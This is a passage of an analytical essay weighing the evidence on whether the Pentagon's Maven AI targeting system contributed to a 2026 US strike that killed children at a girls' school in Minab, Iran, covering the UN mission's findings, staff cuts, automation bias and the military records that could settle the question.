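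KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages by 19 June. That month Trump cited an investigation, whose findings the public couldn't read, when he said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. An Associated Press reconstruction, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 2 July, quoted an anonymous official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school.

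Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN found that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Such delays can lead to lost evidence, as officers forget details and engineers update the software.

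On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a public release date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes suggest that commanders thought their checks had failed. They are poor evidence about Maven's part in the strike, because an army might add AI checks whether the original mistake came from people, software or both. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of fault, partly so that people aren't afraid to make them.

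### What the UN mission found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report in September. Applying the same standard of proof as the chemical weapons investigators, it found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had hit the school and committed a war crime. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protesters (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so it is hard to dismiss the mission as friendly to Tehran.

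News accounts differ on which war crime the mission found in Minab. Anzalone quotes a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The accounts agree that the mission found no deliberate plan to kill children. It found that US forces were reckless, meaning they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead without properly checking.

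The legal scholar Gabor Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Recklessness depends on what people knew, which is hard to establish without their files. The mission could point to the school's visible history and to civil society groups that considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation.

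The passages these news accounts quote concern outdated intelligence and the failure to verify it, and don't mention AI. The mission didn't need to determine AI's role to reach its conclusion, because an officer who approves an attack without checking whether a building is still military is reckless whether an analyst or a program proposed the target. A finding on the war crime therefore neither supports nor weakens any of the four claims about the software.

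However, the report includes a detail that is missing from the anonymous accounts of an old database entry. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, says the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, since an officer might have received a tip about a commander and looked up the building in the database. But if the tip was the reason for the attack, Maven's recommendation may have made little difference.

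The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd, another Iranian city, on the same day. It identified the weapon as an American PrSM missile, although the United States denies carrying out the attack. Outside evidence established about as much there as in Minab, identifying the weapon and the victims. Minab differs because insiders described how the school became a target.

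### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Best public evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Officials' statements about Maven in the Iran campaign | Established |
| Use | Maven's part in almost all US strikes in Iran, and Bloomberg's sources on this site | Very likely |
| Contribution | Bloomberg's sources on over-trust and speed | Plausible but unproven |
| Error | None, because an outdated record could explain the output | Not shown |

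Deployment is the easiest part to establish. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

The evidence that Maven was used is stronger here than in the al-Qaim case. If we again take "almost all" US strikes in Iran to mean 95%, the odds that Maven supported this one start at 19 to 1. Bloomberg's account adds evidence about this school. If a cautious reader thinks such an account is only three times as likely to appear if Maven recommended the site than if it didn't, the odds rise to 57 to 1, a probability of about 98%. An official investigator would still want to interview the sources before making a finding.

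Contribution is harder to establish because the site was already in the database, so officers might have attacked it that morning without any AI recommendation. The missiles struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. They would probably have killed few children if they had hit at night, or two days later, when parents would have been keeping their children at home because of the war. An investigator therefore has to ask what put the building on the list for that morning, as well as what put it in the database.

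Speed could have contributed by making the first day's list longer. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. If staff working without it had been able to prepare only 400, and had picked them at random from the same 1,000, the school would have had a 60% chance of staying off the list. But they would have started with the most important sites, and a naval compound where they expected to find a senior commander could easily have been among them.

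A longer list also leaves less time for each target. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 48 hours, without a break, would have less than three minutes for each. Ten teams sharing the list would have almost half an hour for each, which is long enough to look at a satellite image and search for the building online. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were, or how much of the checking they had finished before the war.

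The claim of error is the weakest of the four. If the database described the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility and Maven passed that on, its output was correct given the data it received. The claim could be stronger if Maven also received the analyst's note or recent images of the school. The note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, but the tool could still have been linked to Maven, which draws on many feeds. If the software had both the old label and clear evidence against it, and was meant to compare them, recommending the site would have been an error.

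### Is AI a distraction?

In April, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) that the debate about AI misses the real problem, a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. American forces had made similar mistakes without Maven, killing at least 42 people at a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

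In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that under Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions. Bloomberg's later reporting fits her argument. Its sources said civilian harm specialists had not assessed the school before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. A specialist might have searched for the building online and found the school's website.

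Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the wall and the separate entrance. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it gives no reason to think that the software in use did no harm. Maven might have recommended the school even if a different tool, which nobody ran, would have flagged the error, so an investigation has to consider recommending targets and checking them separately.

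The opposing argument is that the database was wrong and people failed to correct it, but the software made those failures more dangerous. An outdated entry among thousands in a database hurts nobody until someone acts on it. By moving the entry onto a short list of recommended targets, Maven may have made it look as if somebody had recently checked it. An officer who saw the recommendation might then have been less likely to ask how old the information was.

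Crootof's own article contains some of the best support for this argument. She warns that AI spreads bad data at unprecedented speed and adds overconfidence, and that keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve the problem because people tend to defer to machines. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By her account, the ship's combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew trusted the icon despite data showing that the plane was something else.

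In that case the system supplied the wrong label, whereas in Minab it seems to have repeated one that came from someone else. An officer looking at a screen can trust a recommendation too much whether the mistake began in the software or in a database from the 1980s.

Crootof is mainly asking whom to hold responsible and what to fix, so a contribution by Maven wouldn't refute her. The staff cuts contributed to the deaths if a specialist would have caught the mistake, and Maven's recommendation also contributed if officers would have checked an unranked entry more carefully. The evidence for the institutional failures is stronger so far, because it comes from more newsrooms and partly from public records, while the evidence that officers trusted Maven too much comes from Bloomberg's sources.

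Crootof is right that blaming software could let officials off too lightly, but blaming people can also be a way to avoid asking whether the software contributed. Officials told The New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error" whatever the investigation found about AI. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements are probably true, but they would be true of almost any strike in which a person approves a decision support system's suggestion. They don't help establish whether that person would have approved the same target without the system.

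### The records that would settle it

The military probably has most of the records that could decide between the two arguments.

| Record | Evidence that Maven contributed | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Strike plans from before the war | The site was missing from the first day's list or scheduled for later | The site was already on the list for that morning |
| Maven's log for the site | Maven ranked the site highly before any officer had chosen it | An officer chose the site first, and Maven only displayed it |
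| Reviewers' logs | Staff approved the recommendation within seconds and rarely rejected others | Staff checked the site against other sources and still thought it was military |
| The intelligence about a commander | It arrived after staff had accepted Maven's recommendation | It arrived first and led an officer to request the strike |

The strike plans would be the most useful, especially if staff drew them up before they ran Maven. If an old plan already listed the compound for the first morning, the case that Maven contributed would be much weaker, though officers might still have dropped the site if they had not trusted the software's recommendation. The reviewers' logs would be harder to interpret. Rejecting 150 of the 1,000 recommendations would show that staff were checking them, but rejecting only two could mean either that staff were approving recommendations without checking them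 or that earlier reviewers had already removed the bad targets.

Investigators could also replay the recommendation if the military kept the right version of Maven and a copy of its data. They could change the site's label from "military facility" to "school" and run the software again. The site would presumably drop off the list, but that would show only that the label mattered, which nobody disputes. Whether Maven mattered depends on the officers' decisions, which nobody can replay, so investigators would need the plans and the reviewers' notes.

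A replay would be more useful for testing the claim of error. Investigators could check whether the data Maven received included the 2019 note and the satellite images. If not, they could add the missing material and see whether the recommendation changed. A change would point to the missing link between the databases as a cause. If Maven recommended the school even when its data included the note, the software would have a problem that a better database wouldn't fix.

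In March the House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had been used "to identify" the school as a target. If the building had been in the database for decades, the Pentagon could truthfully answer no, even if Maven had moved it onto the first day's list. The Democrats would learn more by asking when the school first appeared on that list, and whether Maven had recommended it by then.
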